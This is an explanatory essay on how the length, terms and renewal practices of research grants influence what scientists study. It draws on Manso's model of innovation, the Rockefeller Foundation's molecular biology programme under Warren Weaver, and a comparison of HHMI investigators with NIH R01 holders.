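# How the length and design of philanthropic grants shape what researchers work on

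## What a research grant fixes and how it can move a research agenda

A research grant is money that a funder pays in advance for research whose outcome nobody can specify exactly. Government agencies, such as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and charitable foundations make grants. Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, distinguish grants from prizes, which a sponsor pays only after success, and from research contracts, which state what the researcher must deliver. A grant gives its holder considerable freedom, so its terms are one of the few ways a funder can influence what people study.

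Suppose two foundations each have $4.2 million for research on the same disease. The first pays two scientists $300,000 a year for seven years and lets them choose what to work on. The second makes seven two-year grants of $600,000, each for a result the applicant has named in advance. A scientist with seven years of funding can get through two years in which nothing works, but one with only two years of funding probably can't, and may well pick a problem she already half knows how to solve. Whether researchers really behave this way, and whether the difference is large enough to change the questions a whole field works on, depends partly on how many other funders the field has, since a scientist who dislikes the second foundation's terms needs a funder like the first to turn to.

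### The terms of a grant

The most visible terms of a grant are its amount and length, and both vary widely. *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) gives examples ranging from £500 for travel to $12.8 billion for an international fusion experiment, and from money for one quick study to a research chair for life.

Grants also differ in who chooses the research question. In an investigator-led grant, the holder chooses it and may change it later. The NIH gives applicants some of this freedom, as they mostly propose their own topics but specialist panels judge the proposals. Other funders pick the topic themselves and publish a request for proposals, a public call for applications on listed subjects. ARPA-E, the US government's agency for advanced energy research, identified a gap in work on semiconductor materials and designed a programme around high-voltage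 devices to fill it. Azoulay and Li think a funder has good reason to set the topic when it knows what output it wants and can describe it. When it wants the most promising research but can't tell where that lies, they would leave the choice to applicants. A foundation can leave even more to the recipient by giving general support, which an organisation may spend on any of its work.

Funders also choose whom to fund. A panel can weigh the written proposal, the applicant's record, or both, and it can make applying easy or laborious. Astronomers in one survey reported spending 116 hours on an average application (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024, *Designing Scientific Grants*), and the European Research Council (ERC) funds only about one in ten applications for its Advanced Grants. Terms like these discourage some people from applying, so they affect the research before any money is paid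 out.

Milestones and renewal follow the award. In an outcome-tied grant, the funder awards or continues funding based on results or milestones named in advance. Overheads, the share of a grant that covers the host institution's general costs, affect who can take part. When US officials built the NIH grant system in 1946, they added 8% to direct costs for overheads so that poorer institutions would not lose money by hosting research.

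A grant's length and the freedom it gives researchers are separate choices. A one-year fellowship can leave the topic open, while a ten-year grant can require building an instrument to an agreed design. Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V*, an essay in a series on science funding, compares the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American biomedical charity, with DARPA, the US military's agency for advanced research. Howard Hughes asks for a broad research programme at the start, makes a general assessment after seven years and rarely ends funding after one. DARPA sets specific milestones and might well end a project within a year. Because the two funders differ in both length and freedom, as real funders often do, it is hard to attribute any difference in their results to either one.

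### Changing what researchers do, or changing who they are

Suppose the foundation with the seven-year grants ends up with the more unusual research. The long grants may have changed what their holders worked on, which is called a treatment effect. But adventurous scientists may also have been keener to apply for a seven-year grant, or the foundation may have preferred them. Either would be a selection effect.

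If the treatment effect is large, a foundation could make cautious scientists bolder by lengthening their grants. If selection explains nearly everything, longer grants will leave them as cautious as before, and the foundation's influence comes from choosing whom to support. That choice can still move a field's agenda, since adventurous scientists without money may have to give up their projects or leave research, but it depends on there being enough such scientists who lack other funding.

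Many studies of grants can't separate the effect of the money from the funder's choice of whom to fund. Thelwall and colleagues describe a Dutch study of social science grants in which the research council mostly rejected weak researchers, yet the winners had substantially worse publication and citation records than rejected applicants with similar scores. This could mean that the council was good at excluding the weakest researchers but bad at spotting the best, or that the grants did harm.

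Evidence from the ERC is more informative because it covers both selection and later behaviour. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarises work by Veugelers and colleagues, who found that the ERC's selection process put high-risk research at a disadvantage. Among early-career scientists, those who won a grant were then more likely to take up risky research than unsuccessful applicants. Established scientists showed no such difference. For early-career scientists, then, the selection process seems to disfavour risk, while the money seems to encourage it. However, unsuccessful applicants are an imperfect comparison group, since the panel had reasons for turning them down.

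Selection also starts before a panel meets, when researchers decide whether to apply. Carnehl and colleagues describe a model by Adda and Ottaviani in which researchers know their own merit, the funder sees only a noisy signal of it, and applying takes effort. Strong candidates apply because they expect a good signal, and weak ones stay away. If the review becomes noisier, weak candidates have a better chance, so more of them apply. A funder that reads proposals carelessly will therefore misjudge more of the applications it receives and also attract a weaker pool of applicants.

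In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) tried to remove selection effects by asking American professors what they would do with a hypothetical grant of randomly assigned size and length. They concluded that grant design probably matters more for who seeks the money than for what the holders do with it. Even so, a well-developed theory explains why length should change behaviour and gives fairly precise conditions under which it should.

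### Why trying something new takes time

The theory comes from *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011), an economic model of how an employer or investor can get someone to innovate. In each of the model's two periods, the worker can use a known method, try a new one, or shirk. The known method has a known chance of success. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it does, the worker learns that it is probably better than the known one. Exploration here means trying the new method, then keeping it if it works and going back to the known one if it fails.

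Pay and effort aside, a worker's choice between a known method and a new one depends on the known method's chance of success, *p*, the new method's expected chance at the start, *q*, and its expected chance after one success, *r*. Over two periods, trying the new method first gives more successes on average when *q* exceeds *p* / (1 + *r* − *p*). If *p* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.75, the threshold is 0.4. A new method with a chance just over 40% is then worth trying even when a 50% method is available, because what the worker learns in the first period improves the choice in the second. Manso adds that with more periods the worker should be willing to give up more early successes, since she has more time to use what she has learned.

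A hypothetical example shows the effect of grant length. A scientist has a known line of work that yields one result a year. A new line would yield nothing for two years, then have a 30% chance of yielding three results a year. If it fails, she returns to the known line. From the third year on, she can therefore expect 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 results a year. Over a grant of *T* years, trying the new line gives 1.6 × (*T* − 2) expected results, while staying with the known line gives *T*.

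| Length of grant | Results from the known line | Expected results from exploring | Chance of success at which exploring breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 | 1.6 | 100% |
| 5 years | 5 | 4.8 | 33% |
| 7 years | 7 | 8 | 20% |

Exploring a new line yields much less than continuing the old one over three years, slightly less over five and more over seven. The two are level at about five years and four months. Perhaps more important, the last column shows that the new line would have to be certain to work to match the old one on a three-year grant, but would need only a one-in-five chance on a seven-year grant. A longer grant therefore widens the range of ideas a sensible scientist would consider. The median grant at the American institutions in Myers and Tham's survey lasts three years.

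The best choice changes if the funder holds a review at the end of year three and stops paying anyone with fewer than three results. A scientist on the known line has three by then, as does an explorer whose new line worked, so both pass. But there is a 70% chance that the new line failed, in which case the explorer has only one result, from her year back on the known line, and loses the last four years of the grant. Her expected total drops from 8 to 5.2 (0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 1), below the 7 she would get by staying on the known line. The known line is therefore the sensible choice again, even though the grant is still seven years long on paper. The review would change nothing if the funder asked for only one result at year three, so its date matters only because of how the funder treats early failure.

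The averages also leave out risk, which matters more to the scientist than to the funder. Even with seven secure years, the explorer has a 70% chance of finishing with five results, fewer than her cautious colleague, and a 30% chance of finishing with fifteen. Someone whose next job depends on a steady record might reasonably decline that gamble. A funder with twenty such grants, whose projects succeed or fail independently, would come out ahead about three times in four by having everyone explore. Azoulay and Li likewise urge funders to judge their grants as a portfolio. The scientist usually can't spread her risk over many projects as the funder can, so a longer grant alone may not persuade her to explore.

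### Tolerating failure without paying for idleness

In Manso's model of incentives, the employer sees only successes and failures, and can't observe which method the worker used or whether she worked at all. Ordinary performance pay is enough to get a worker to stick with the known method. To get her to explore a new one, the employer should pay nothing for early success, because the known method is the easiest way to produce it, and should reward later success instead. A worker who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the best contract may pay for early failure, since failure is then good evidence that the worker tried the new method.

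The promise has to be credible too. Manso shows that a series of short contracts works as well as a long one if the employer wants the worker to use the known method. Short contracts are always worse for encouraging exploration, and in some cases they cannot induce it at all. The worker also needs feedback to learn when the new method has failed and should be given up. By this reasoning, a year-three review that offers advice and carries no penalty would be useful.

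A lack of results can also come from idleness, and Manso's model allows for this. In the model, the threat of dismissal helps when the worker's main temptation is to shirk, but tends to hurt when her main temptation is to play safe. Research scientists are probably more tempted to play safe. Carnehl and colleagues point out that curiosity and the wish for recognition already push scientists to work, though the wish for recognition can also push them towards quick publication.

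A funder that can tell failure from lack of effort may be able to threaten to withdraw money without discouraging risky projects. Carnehl and colleagues describe a model by Maurer and Scotchmer in which the funder gives every newcomer a grant and renews it only for those who did the work. Productive researchers then work hard because they expect to want money again, and the others drop out after one grant. This is compatible with Manso's advice, though the two seem opposed, because Maurer and Scotchmer assume that the funder learns whether the researcher worked, while Manso's employer sees only whether the work succeeded. Carnehl and colleagues call perfect monitoring a rather stringent assumption, and the newer the line of research, the fewer people there are who could judge the effort.

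Manso wrote about pay rather than grants. The closest most funders come to rewarding late success is awarding another grant, so how they handle renewals matters a good deal.

### How long the money really lasts

The grant horizon is the period for which a researcher can count on the money, including likely renewals, so it can be much longer than the term in the award letter. *Mapping philanthropic support of science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2024) offers the broadest evidence on this for American philanthropy. It uses 3.6 million tax forms that US nonprofits filed for 2010 to 2019 and identifies 926,124 grants, worth $208 billion, to universities and other institutions involved in science. The total reached about $30 billion a year, comparable to what the NIH gives out. That figure overstates research funding, because donors earmark only 30% to 40% of their gifts to universities for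 research. Grants explicitly for research or health came to nearly $4 billion a year.

The top 200 funders, 0.3% of the total, supplied 66% of the money, although more than 7,000 funders each gave at least $1 million over the decade.

Funders tend to keep giving to institutions they have already funded. Shekhtman and colleagues found that 69% of funding relationships repeated after one year and 60% after two, compared with 8% in a randomised network. Nearly 90% of relationships that had already lasted seven years continued into the next year. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government funder of basic science outside medicine, kept 78% of its recipients after one year, more than the philanthropic funders did, but over nine years it kept 32% and they kept 40%. The pattern was similar for grants specifically for research, 64% of which repeated after a year.

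A researcher whose annual grant had a 90% chance of renewal each year would have a 53% chance of seven unbroken years of funding, so she could plan much further ahead than the single year on paper. With a 69% chance of renewal, that falls to 11%. A new grantee should expect something nearer the lower chance, because funding relationships that have lasted seven years exclude all those that ended sooner.

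Even the lower figure may make her position look better than it is. Shekhtman and colleagues measured ties between funders and institutions, and a university can keep a donor for a decade while the money moves from one laboratory to another. Harvard received grants from 372 foundations in 2019. Some of the repeat grants may also be instalments of a single multi-year award.

Tax forms don't record why funders renewed their grants, and for exploration the reason matters as much as the rate. Shekhtman and colleagues suggest that some of the stability may be inertia, and they note that the typical relationship involved about the same sum after seven years as in the first year. Inertia would suit a scientist with a slow, uncertain project, because she would keep her funding through years without results. If a funder renews only where it sees results, a 90% renewal rate mostly describes the prospects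 of people who continued established work, and anyone considering a new direction can count on funding only until the next review.

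## The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology, 1932 to the 1950s

Molecular biology explains living things through the structure and behaviour of their molecules, such as proteins and DNA. The Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity endowed by the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, began a programme of grants for this work in 1933, five years before the field had a name. Its grants typically lasted three years, but renewals gave some holders ten or twenty years of support. Records suggest that the money changed what some scientists worked on. The grantees' Nobel prizes, which admirers often cite when they credit the programme with creating the field, are weaker evidence than they seem.

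### How the foundation came to choose a field

In the 1920s the Rockefeller charities supported science mainly by paying for buildings and endowments. Kohler (1976), in *The Management of Science*, reports that one of them, the International Education Board, spent $16 million on the natural sciences between 1923 and 1929, of which only 1.6% went directly to research. The officers were wary of picking scientists or topics, because critics already suspected a rich foundation of wanting to tell people what to do. They gave to a few strong institutions and let them decide. By the mid-1920s, American universities had grown too large for the charities to influence this way. In 1928 Raymond Fosdick, Rockefeller's chief counsel, merged the charities into a single foundation, with a division for each branch of knowledge and officers who would choose research to support.

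Warren Weaver, a mathematician from the University of Wisconsin, became director of the foundation's natural sciences division in January 1932. His budget was about $2 million a year. *Warren Weaver* (Rees, 1987) describes this as a large percentage of the money then available to support research in the United States. Government and industry spent more, but mostly on research they designed and carried out themselves. A university scientist who disliked Weaver's terms therefore had few other sources of funding.

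Weaver wanted to apply the instruments and methods of physics and chemistry to biological problems, as biologists had been proposing for years. Kohler regards the foundation's choice of this field as largely a historical accident. Weaver's predecessor, the plant physiologist Herman Spoehr, had suggested funding the basic science behind agriculture and forestry, but he resigned in August 1931.

The Depression narrowed the programme further. Weaver's first plan, from autumn 1932, also covered earth science, psychology and parts of physics, chemistry and mathematics. The foundation's president, Max Mason, struck out most of these, and the trustees ended the earth science grants in 1934. The yield on the foundation's investments had fallen from 6.59% of their book value in 1929 to 4.21% in 1933, while the cost of winding up old programmes was rising. Weaver's concentration on biology, which later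 looked like foresight, owed a good deal to this shortage of money. Kohler thinks the cuts helped Weaver, because they left him with a coherent programme.

### Finding scientists and paying them

Weaver had no training in biology, so at first he relied on committees of the US National Research Council to judge people and proposals. As he grew more confident, he and his staff looked for grantees themselves. They visited laboratories, asked scientists they trusted about other scientists, and recorded what they heard in diaries and letters for the foundation's files. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the officers sought out researchers whose work crossed disciplines and persuaded them to take up biological problems.

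The foundation could decide quickly. In January 1934 Weaver wrote in his diary that Elmer Miller, a researcher at the University of Chicago, claimed his group could "clean up the vitamin work" in a year with Rockefeller money. About four weeks later the foundation approved a project at Chicago to analyse biological substances by the light they absorb. The trustees voted on large grants but had no expertise in the science, so decisions depended a good deal on what the officers thought of the people involved.

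The money took several forms. Fellowships paid for scientists' training, and the officers thought committees of experts were best placed to award them. Grants-in-aid of $100 to $1,000 paid for small, specific pieces of research and were meant particularly for former fellows in their first jobs. The most important form was the project grant, which averaged about $6,700 a year and usually ran for three years. These grants typically paid for applying a physical technique to a biological problem, and often brought physical scientists and biologists together. One went to the chemist Harold Urey and a group of biologists at Columbia University to use heavy water to study living things. Another went to The Svedberg in Sweden to adapt the ultracentrifuge, which spins samples fast enough to separate large molecules, for biochemistry.

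Weaver had hoped to make grants to institutions, which would distribute the money through their own research committees, but the financial crisis of 1933 and 1934 forced him to suspend these grants and rely on project grants instead. By the end of 1933 his division had made only five project grants, on a budget of $185,000. A temporary ban on commitments longer than a year had kept the sums down. A year later the division had 39 projects, 16 of them in biochemistry and biophysics. Project grants suited both Weaver and the trustees. They were large enough to avoid complaints about scattering money but small enough not to look extravagant. Weaver could choose carefully because each grant paid for a named project, and the universities paid the overheads.

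Grantees whose work went well could get further money. The foundation made four grants, totalling just over $11,000, to improve a single instrument for analysing blood at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In October 1934 two scientists in the Netherlands, the physicist Leonard Ornstein in Utrecht and the microbiologist Albert Kluyver in Delft, asked for money to run a joint group. In September 1935 the trustees approved a grant that covered about two years from January 1936. The foundation kept funding the group until 1957, long after Ornstein's death.

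Support at Utrecht therefore lasted more than twenty years, about ten times the term of the first award. Ornstein and Kluyver couldn't have known this in 1936, so their grant horizon was shorter, but Weaver's grantees had some reason to expect continued support. Weaver directed the division for over two decades with the same broad aim, and he had told the trustees from the start that he wanted a long-range programme. A series of short grants under such a director is probably closer to Manso's credible long contract than it appears from the award letters.

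### The funder's field and the scientists' problems

The programme doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of grant. Kohler (1978), in *A Policy for the Advancement of Science*, writes that Weaver played an active part in selecting areas of research but did not intrude on the research itself. Grantees decided how to attack a problem and what to do when an approach failed. They had less freedom than an investigator-led grant gives, however, because each project had to fit the programme. Mason ruled that intrinsic interest alone was not enough to get a proposal funded, and Weaver could sometimes discreetly influence a project before he funded it. The programme's principles did set aside a small sum for "unpredictable but unquestionable opportunities".

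Several eminent scientists thought even this was too much direction. When the foundation reviewed its work in 1934, it asked for advice from a committee led by Simon Flexner, who ran the Rockefeller Institute, a medical research centre where department heads chose their own problems. Flexner argued that the plan would shut out some kinds of research and tempt scientists into others for the sake of grants. He also suspected that the officers had chosen some projects more because they fitted the plan than because they were likely to work. Henry Dakin, a chemist with a private laboratory, asked for less planning and more opportunism.

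Fosdick kept the programme but accepted part of the criticism. He wrote that if a foundation announced an interest in astronomy, plenty of institutions would develop a zeal for it, and he told the officers to be careful with this power. But the review's changes to grant design mostly strengthened the foundation's direction of research. The trustees abolished the grants that universities could spend on research as they wished, and trimmed fellowships in mathematics, physics and medicine that had no connection with the special programmes.

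In 1936, Weaver admitted that a considerable part of the programme's money had increased the quantity of research in the chosen fields without significantly changing its nature or quality. But he also claimed that some research and "reorientations of interest" would not have happened without the programme. His examples included the work of Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech).

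Pauling received his first Rockefeller grant in 1930, before Weaver arrived. Mason, a physicist who had run the division for a time, was interested in X-ray crystallography, a way of working out how atoms are arranged in a crystal from the pattern of X-rays it scatters. Pauling was then using it on minerals and other fairly simple substances. After the programme changed in 1933, chemists needed a link to biology to get Rockefeller money. By 1936 Pauling was publishing on haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. History of Information's *Warren Weaver Coins the Term "Molecular Biology"* notes that the foundation gave him grants in 1938 to study haemoglobin's structure. He was still applying to Weaver in 1945. In 1951 he and his colleagues worked out the alpha helix, a coil found in many proteins, by building models that followed the rules of chemical bonding he had spent years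 establishing.

This looks like a treatment effect, since the foundation moved Pauling towards proteins, though he supplied the method. It came 21 years after the first grant. The evidence is limited because Weaver was judging his own programme and chemists elsewhere were also becoming interested in proteins. Pauling was already a leading chemist with a secure post, so he risked less by changing subject than a younger scientist would have.

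Weaver also changed biochemistry by choosing whom to fund. Kohler found that few of Weaver's grantees in biochemistry were people the discipline would have considered its own, and that the older leaders of American biochemistry were conspicuously absent. Most grantees were chemists, physicists, physiologists and other outsiders. The grants produced a new generation of biochemists who knew how to use isotopes and ultracentrifuges, partly because Weaver did not fund the people who already dominated the field.

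### What the foundation turned down

The criteria that favoured Pauling worked against other research. Weaver looked for fields with some record of success and good prospects of more, where a moderate sum would produce visible results. He thought embryology was healthy but that chemistry and X-rays would not transform it for years, and he was content to let it stay small.

This view affected the Theoretical Biology Club, one of the more ambitious groups in British biology. Its members were biologists, philosophers and physical scientists, including Joseph Needham, a Cambridge biochemist who worked on embryos. They wanted to explain how living things acquire their form, and thought this would need new theory as well as new instruments. The foundation refused to fund the group's plans for joint research at Cambridge, and the group broke up in the late 1930s. It is hard to say whether biology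 lost much, because no comparable group received the money. Later biologists did return to the question of form, with tools the club lacked, but the work might have come sooner if the foundation had funded the club.

Individual members could still get support. Dorothy Wrinch, a mathematician in the club, was on Weaver's 1936 list of scientists whose work showed the programme's deeper influence. Her theory of protein structure attracted great attention but turned out to be wrong, and Pauling was among its fiercest critics. The foundation also paid for work on "mitogenetic radiation", rays supposedly given off by dividing cells, but scientists had abandoned the idea by the end of the decade. Weaver was evidently willing to back ideas that fitted his programme even if they might fail. But an applicant refused because of their subject could do little except change it.

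Three-year project grants were not enough to draw able young physicists into biophysics. Weaver believed in the subject, but in 1938 he observed that they hesitated to enter it because it offered too little chance of a permanent job. The foundation was unwilling to pay for the endowed professorships, laboratories and training that would have changed this. Project grants could persuade established chemists to study proteins, since they would still have jobs afterwards.

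### Fifteen Nobel prizes out of eighteen

The best-known evidence for the programme's success is a count of Nobel prizewinners, which Weaver reported in his 1970 autobiography and Rees repeats. In the late 1960s the geneticist George Beadle identified 18 people who had won Nobel prizes between 1954 and 1965 and had been involved in some aspect of molecular biology. Fifteen of them had received help from the Rockefeller Foundation, on average more than 19 years before the prize. Beadle was himself a Rockefeller grantee and won the prize in 1958. A later account by the Linda Hall Library, an American science library, raises the count to "all but one" of the 18 and says all the money came from Weaver.

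The 19-year gap shows that the foundation wasn't just adding its name to famous scientists after they had won, but the scientists weren't necessarily unknown when Weaver found them. His 1933 principles called for "leading men and institutions", and some early project grants went to people who already had Nobel prizes, including Svedberg and the Danish scientists Niels Bohr and August Krogh. Choosing someone already prominent, such as the best-known chemist in California, and waiting two decades takes some patience, but much less insight than finding someone obscure.

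How impressive this count is depends mostly on how many other able scientists the foundation funded. If it had supported 80% of the people with a realistic chance of such a prize, with no special skill in picking future winners, it would have had an even chance of counting 15 or more winners out of 18. At 70%, the chance would have been about one in six, and at 50%, less than one in two hundred. The count is impressive only if the foundation funded well below 80% of the able candidates.

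Neither Weaver nor Rees gives that share, but it was probably large. The programme spent roughly $90 million between 1932 and 1959, or about $3.3 million a year. That would have paid for some 500 project grants at any one time if each had been the average size for the 1930s. The real number was probably lower because later grants were often bigger, but even half as many would have reached much of a young field. "Help" might also include something as small as a $500 grant-in-aid, or a fellowship whose recipient somebody else had chosen.

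Even when a grant was large, other funders often shared the credit. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, points out that Rockefeller money paid for assistants and X-ray equipment in the Cambridge laboratory where James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953. Their research unit belonged to the Medical Research Council, a British government funder, and the X-ray photographs that helped them most came from King's College London. Watson and Crick may well have needed the Rockefeller equipment less than the Roundtable's account implies.

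The count is therefore weak evidence of whether the foundation chose people well, and weaker evidence of whether its money caused the discoveries. A letter from one grantee is more useful on the second question. Max Delbrück, a German physicist who moved into biology and helped to found the genetics of viruses, told Weaver in 1967 that he would hardly have been able to make his contributions without the foundation's encouragement in 1937 and its support until the mid-1940s. Delbrück was writing to a former patron and may have given the foundation too much credit. But a physicist with little record in biology, newly arrived in a foreign country, would plausibly have struggled to find another funder. He won his Nobel prize in 1969, too late for Beadle's count.

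### What historians have made of the programme

Historians have disagreed about the programme since the 1970s. Kohler presents Weaver as a new kind of "manager of science", who set priorities for a large area of research while leaving the laboratory work to others. He argues that the programme profoundly affected several disciplines, especially biochemistry. His account rests on the foundation's own records, which are good evidence of what the officers intended but weaker evidence of what would have happened without their involvement.

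Pnina Abir-Am challenged this kind of account in *The Discourse of Physical Power and Biological Knowledge in the 1930s* (1982). She argued that the foundation mainly transferred techniques from the physical sciences into biology, that this did much less for the ideas of molecular biology than is usually claimed, and that the physical scientists tended to dominate the biologists they worked with. The foundation's rejection of the Cambridge group supports her case, since it favoured people with instruments over people who were trying to rethink biology.

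Her claim about domination doesn't fit some projects well. At Utrecht, the biologists were lost at first among Ornstein's physicists, but within a year Kluyver reported excellent relations and said he had learned a great deal about accurate measurement. The Chicago project made less progress when it had no biological partner. Two projects are too few to judge the whole programme, but they suggest that collaborations worked when both sides contributed.

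Four scholars replied to Abir-Am in the journal *Social Studies of Science* in 1984. Edward Yoxen doubted that the transfer of techniques was as central to the programme as she thought. Robert Olby discussed Weaver's support for Pauling and for William Astbury, who used X-rays at Leeds to study fibres such as wool. Ditta Bartels asked whether the funding policy had succeeded or failed, and John Fuerst connected the foundation's role to the definition of molecular biology. Abir-Am answered all four in an article, accusing her opponents in its title of "deterministic sociology" and "apologetic history".

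Much of the disagreement seems to be about what "molecular biology" means. The term probably first appeared in the foundation's annual report in 1938, where it meant the use of delicate modern techniques to examine the finer details of life. By that definition the foundation was central, because it had paid for many of the instruments. If the subject is mainly how genes carry information, the foundation's role was more modest. Kay (2001), in *Biopower*, traces some of the models behind the genetic code to code-breaking in the Second World War. Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei did the decisive experiment in 1961 at the NIH, with government money.

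Kay focuses more on the foundation's purpose. She argues that Weaver's programme aimed to use the life sciences, including psychology, for social control, and that he favoured research on molecules because he believed it would make living things easier to predict and control. She developed this argument in a book on Caltech, one of the foundation's largest grantees. Weaver's own words strongly support her. In 1934 he asked the trustees whether genetics might allow people to breed "superior men", and whether science could bring sex under rational control and "rationalize human behavior".

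Weaver, however, was trying to win over trustees who doubted that basic research was useful in an economic crisis. One of them wanted a large share of the foundation's money spent on studying crime. When Fosdick moved hormones and sex research to the medical division in 1937, Weaver was rather relieved and asked to expand into organic chemistry. Someone whose main aim was social control would probably have fought to keep those subjects. Kay's argument explains how Weaver justified the programme, and perhaps why the trustees accepted it, better than it explains what Pauling or Delbrück did with the money.

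### Agriculture, and a small grant for artificial intelligence

After the Second World War, the US government began to fund biological research on a scale the foundation couldn't match. In 1951 Weaver presented a plan to move money out of molecular biology, and turned his attention to farming in Latin America. According to CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations*, he had fervently hoped that federal money would not take over the support of basic medical research. The foundation's own account dates the end of the programme to 1951, but the change was gradual. The Utrecht grants lasted another six years, and in 1958 the foundation's president still described the life sciences as its main scientific interest.

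The foundation had a scientific reason to move into agriculture, since plant breeders could use what molecular biologists had learned. The move also shows that a foundation can leave a field much more easily once other funders have arrived. Grantees who lost Rockefeller money in the 1950s could apply to the NIH or the NSF, whereas a chemist whom Weaver turned down in 1933 had no comparable funder to approach.

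The foundation was more cautious with another new field. In 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues asked it to pay for a summer meeting at Dartmouth College on how machines might be made to think. Their proposal contains the first known use of the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy requested $13,500 for two months. Weaver was lukewarm but left the decision to Robert Morison, the director of biological and medical research, who offered $7,500 for five weeks. In a letter of 30 November 1955, quoted by the Rockefeller Archive Center, Morison called the grant "a modest gamble for exploring a new approach" and explained that his colleagues were reluctant to risk a substantial sum on something so hard to grasp. Judith Hertog writes in the *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine* that the workshop lasted eight weeks.

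Morison's grant was about the size of one year of a 1930s project grant, without adjusting for inflation. That was reasonable for a trial, and the foundation had often started small in biology too. But in biology, the officers had followed small grants with larger ones because they had already decided that the field mattered. The foundation's support for computer science peaked with the Dartmouth meeting. IBM, Bell Laboratories and the RAND Corporation had all helped their own researchers attend, and military and corporate money increasingly drove the field over the following years.

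## Howard Hughes investigators compared with scientists on federal grants

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) chooses biomedical scientists and lets them decide what to study, whereas Warren Weaver chose a field and then looked for scientists willing to work in it. Most comparable scientists in the United States depend on NIH, which mainly pays for projects they have described in advance, so economists have compared the two groups' later work. HHMI's investigators publish far more of the most-cited papers. The terms of their funding probably explain part of the difference, but the widely repeated estimate that those terms nearly doubled the number of such papers is shaky. The comparison also can't show how much of any effect comes from having more time.

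### Appointing a person

HHMI employs its investigators and pays their salaries and research costs while they keep their university posts and laboratories. They can also request expensive equipment. Appointments now last seven years and can be renewed indefinitely, subject to review. Applicants must have held an independent faculty post for at least seven years. Harvard Medical School puts the support at roughly $11 million per person over the term.

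HHMI investigator positions are scarce. The latest round added 26 investigators to a group of more than 250, according to GEN's *HHMI Names 26 New Investigators While Investing $300M in Their Work*. HHMI holds the competition only every five years, and UC Davis Health's *HHMI Competitions* lists the next one for September 2027 to March 2028.

HHMI lengthened investigators' first term from five years to seven in 2018, as Inside Philanthropy's *The Sweetest Funding Gig for Biomedical Researchers Just Got Even Sweeter* describes. In the early 1990s, the length depended on academic rank, and 70% of new investigators got five years.

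How HHMI handles renewal matters more than the official length of its appointments. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2011) followed investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. Manso's theory of innovation predicts that tolerance of early failure encourages exploration. At the first review, 15.5% of the investigators lost their appointments, compared with 28.3% of the remainder at the second. A scientist's publications made no detectable difference to the first decision, and investigators told the economists that reviewers at that stage mostly wanted to see that they had taken on new and uncertain projects. At the second review, each additional paper in the top 1% by citations raised the chance of renewal by about five percentage points.

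Investigators who failed a review still got two more years of funding while they looked for other support. An investigator with a five-year appointment could therefore count on seven years of funding, with an 85% chance of at least ten and a 61% chance of at least fifteen. José Luis Ricón, who writes about science funding on Nintil, gives the median as 16 years.

### Funding a project

The R01 is NIH's standard grant for research that a scientist proposes herself. She chooses the question, but must plan the experiments years ahead and has limited freedom to change course before the next application. Review panels often want substantial preliminary evidence, so many applicants submit work that is already well advanced. The average R01 paid $225,000 a year in direct costs in 2007, and R01s now usually last four or five years. Ricón puts the initial chance of renewal at about 30%, so an R01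 holder's grant horizon is often not much longer than the grant.

The R01 gives scientists a lot of freedom, but using it can be risky, as Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, found. In 1980 he proposed three projects to NIH. The reviewers liked two, which built on his earlier work, but thought the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third project. Most scientists in his position would probably have followed the advice, but he put nearly all his effort into that project. He later wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if he had failed to get strong results in time. By 1984 he had them, and the reviewers of his renewal wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel prize for the work in 2007.

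### NIH's move to paying up front

Until 2025, NIH typically approved a grant for several years but paid it one year at a time. It had no legal obligation to pay for the later years, but it nearly always did. According to a count cited in the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026), NIH ended fewer than six grants early between 2012 and January 2025. By April 2026 the government had terminated 1,392 grants, though it later reinstated many.

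In 2025 NIH began paying more grants in full at the start. Its stated reason is budget flexibility, since money promised to old projects takes up much of each year's budget. In the short run, the change leaves money for fewer new grants. For example, an institute with $10 million a year for new five-year grants of $200,000 a year can start 50 if it pays annually and 10 if it pays in full. If it splits the money evenly between the two methods, it can start 30, which is 40% fewer than if it paid annually. R&D World's *What the NIH's new funding model means for your lab* reports a similar estimate for NIH as a whole by Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of its institutes, who calculated a drop from about 10,000 grants to 6,200. The shortage should ease after a few years, because grants already paid in full don't use money from later budgets.

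NIH paid about 10% of its new and renewed research project grants up front in 2024 and 25% in 2025, according to public records analyzed in *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) by the AAMC, which represents American medical schools. Over the same year, the success rate for project grant applications fell from 19% to 13%, partly because researchers submitted more applications. The number of researchers winning R01s fell from 7,720 to 5,885, according to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*. Congress then barred NIH from spending more on advance payment in 2026 than it had in 2025. The share paid up front fell to 22%, and the total number of new and renewed grants of all kinds recovered to within 2% of its 2024 level. NIH's budget request for 2027, quoted in AAMC's *NIH Forward Funding*, proposes paying all new and renewed research project grants in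 full at the start.

Paying up front makes an R01 slightly more like an HHMI appointment, since a scientist with five years of money in hand needn't worry about next year's budget. It doesn't make the grant longer, make renewal more lenient or free her to change the project. It also doesn't fully protect her from cancellation, because the grants that the government terminated included $539 million that NIH had committed but grantees hadn't spent. So far, the change has mostly affected other types of grants. Over half the grants that NIH paid up front in 2026 were small two-year exploratory awards, and only 15% were R01s.

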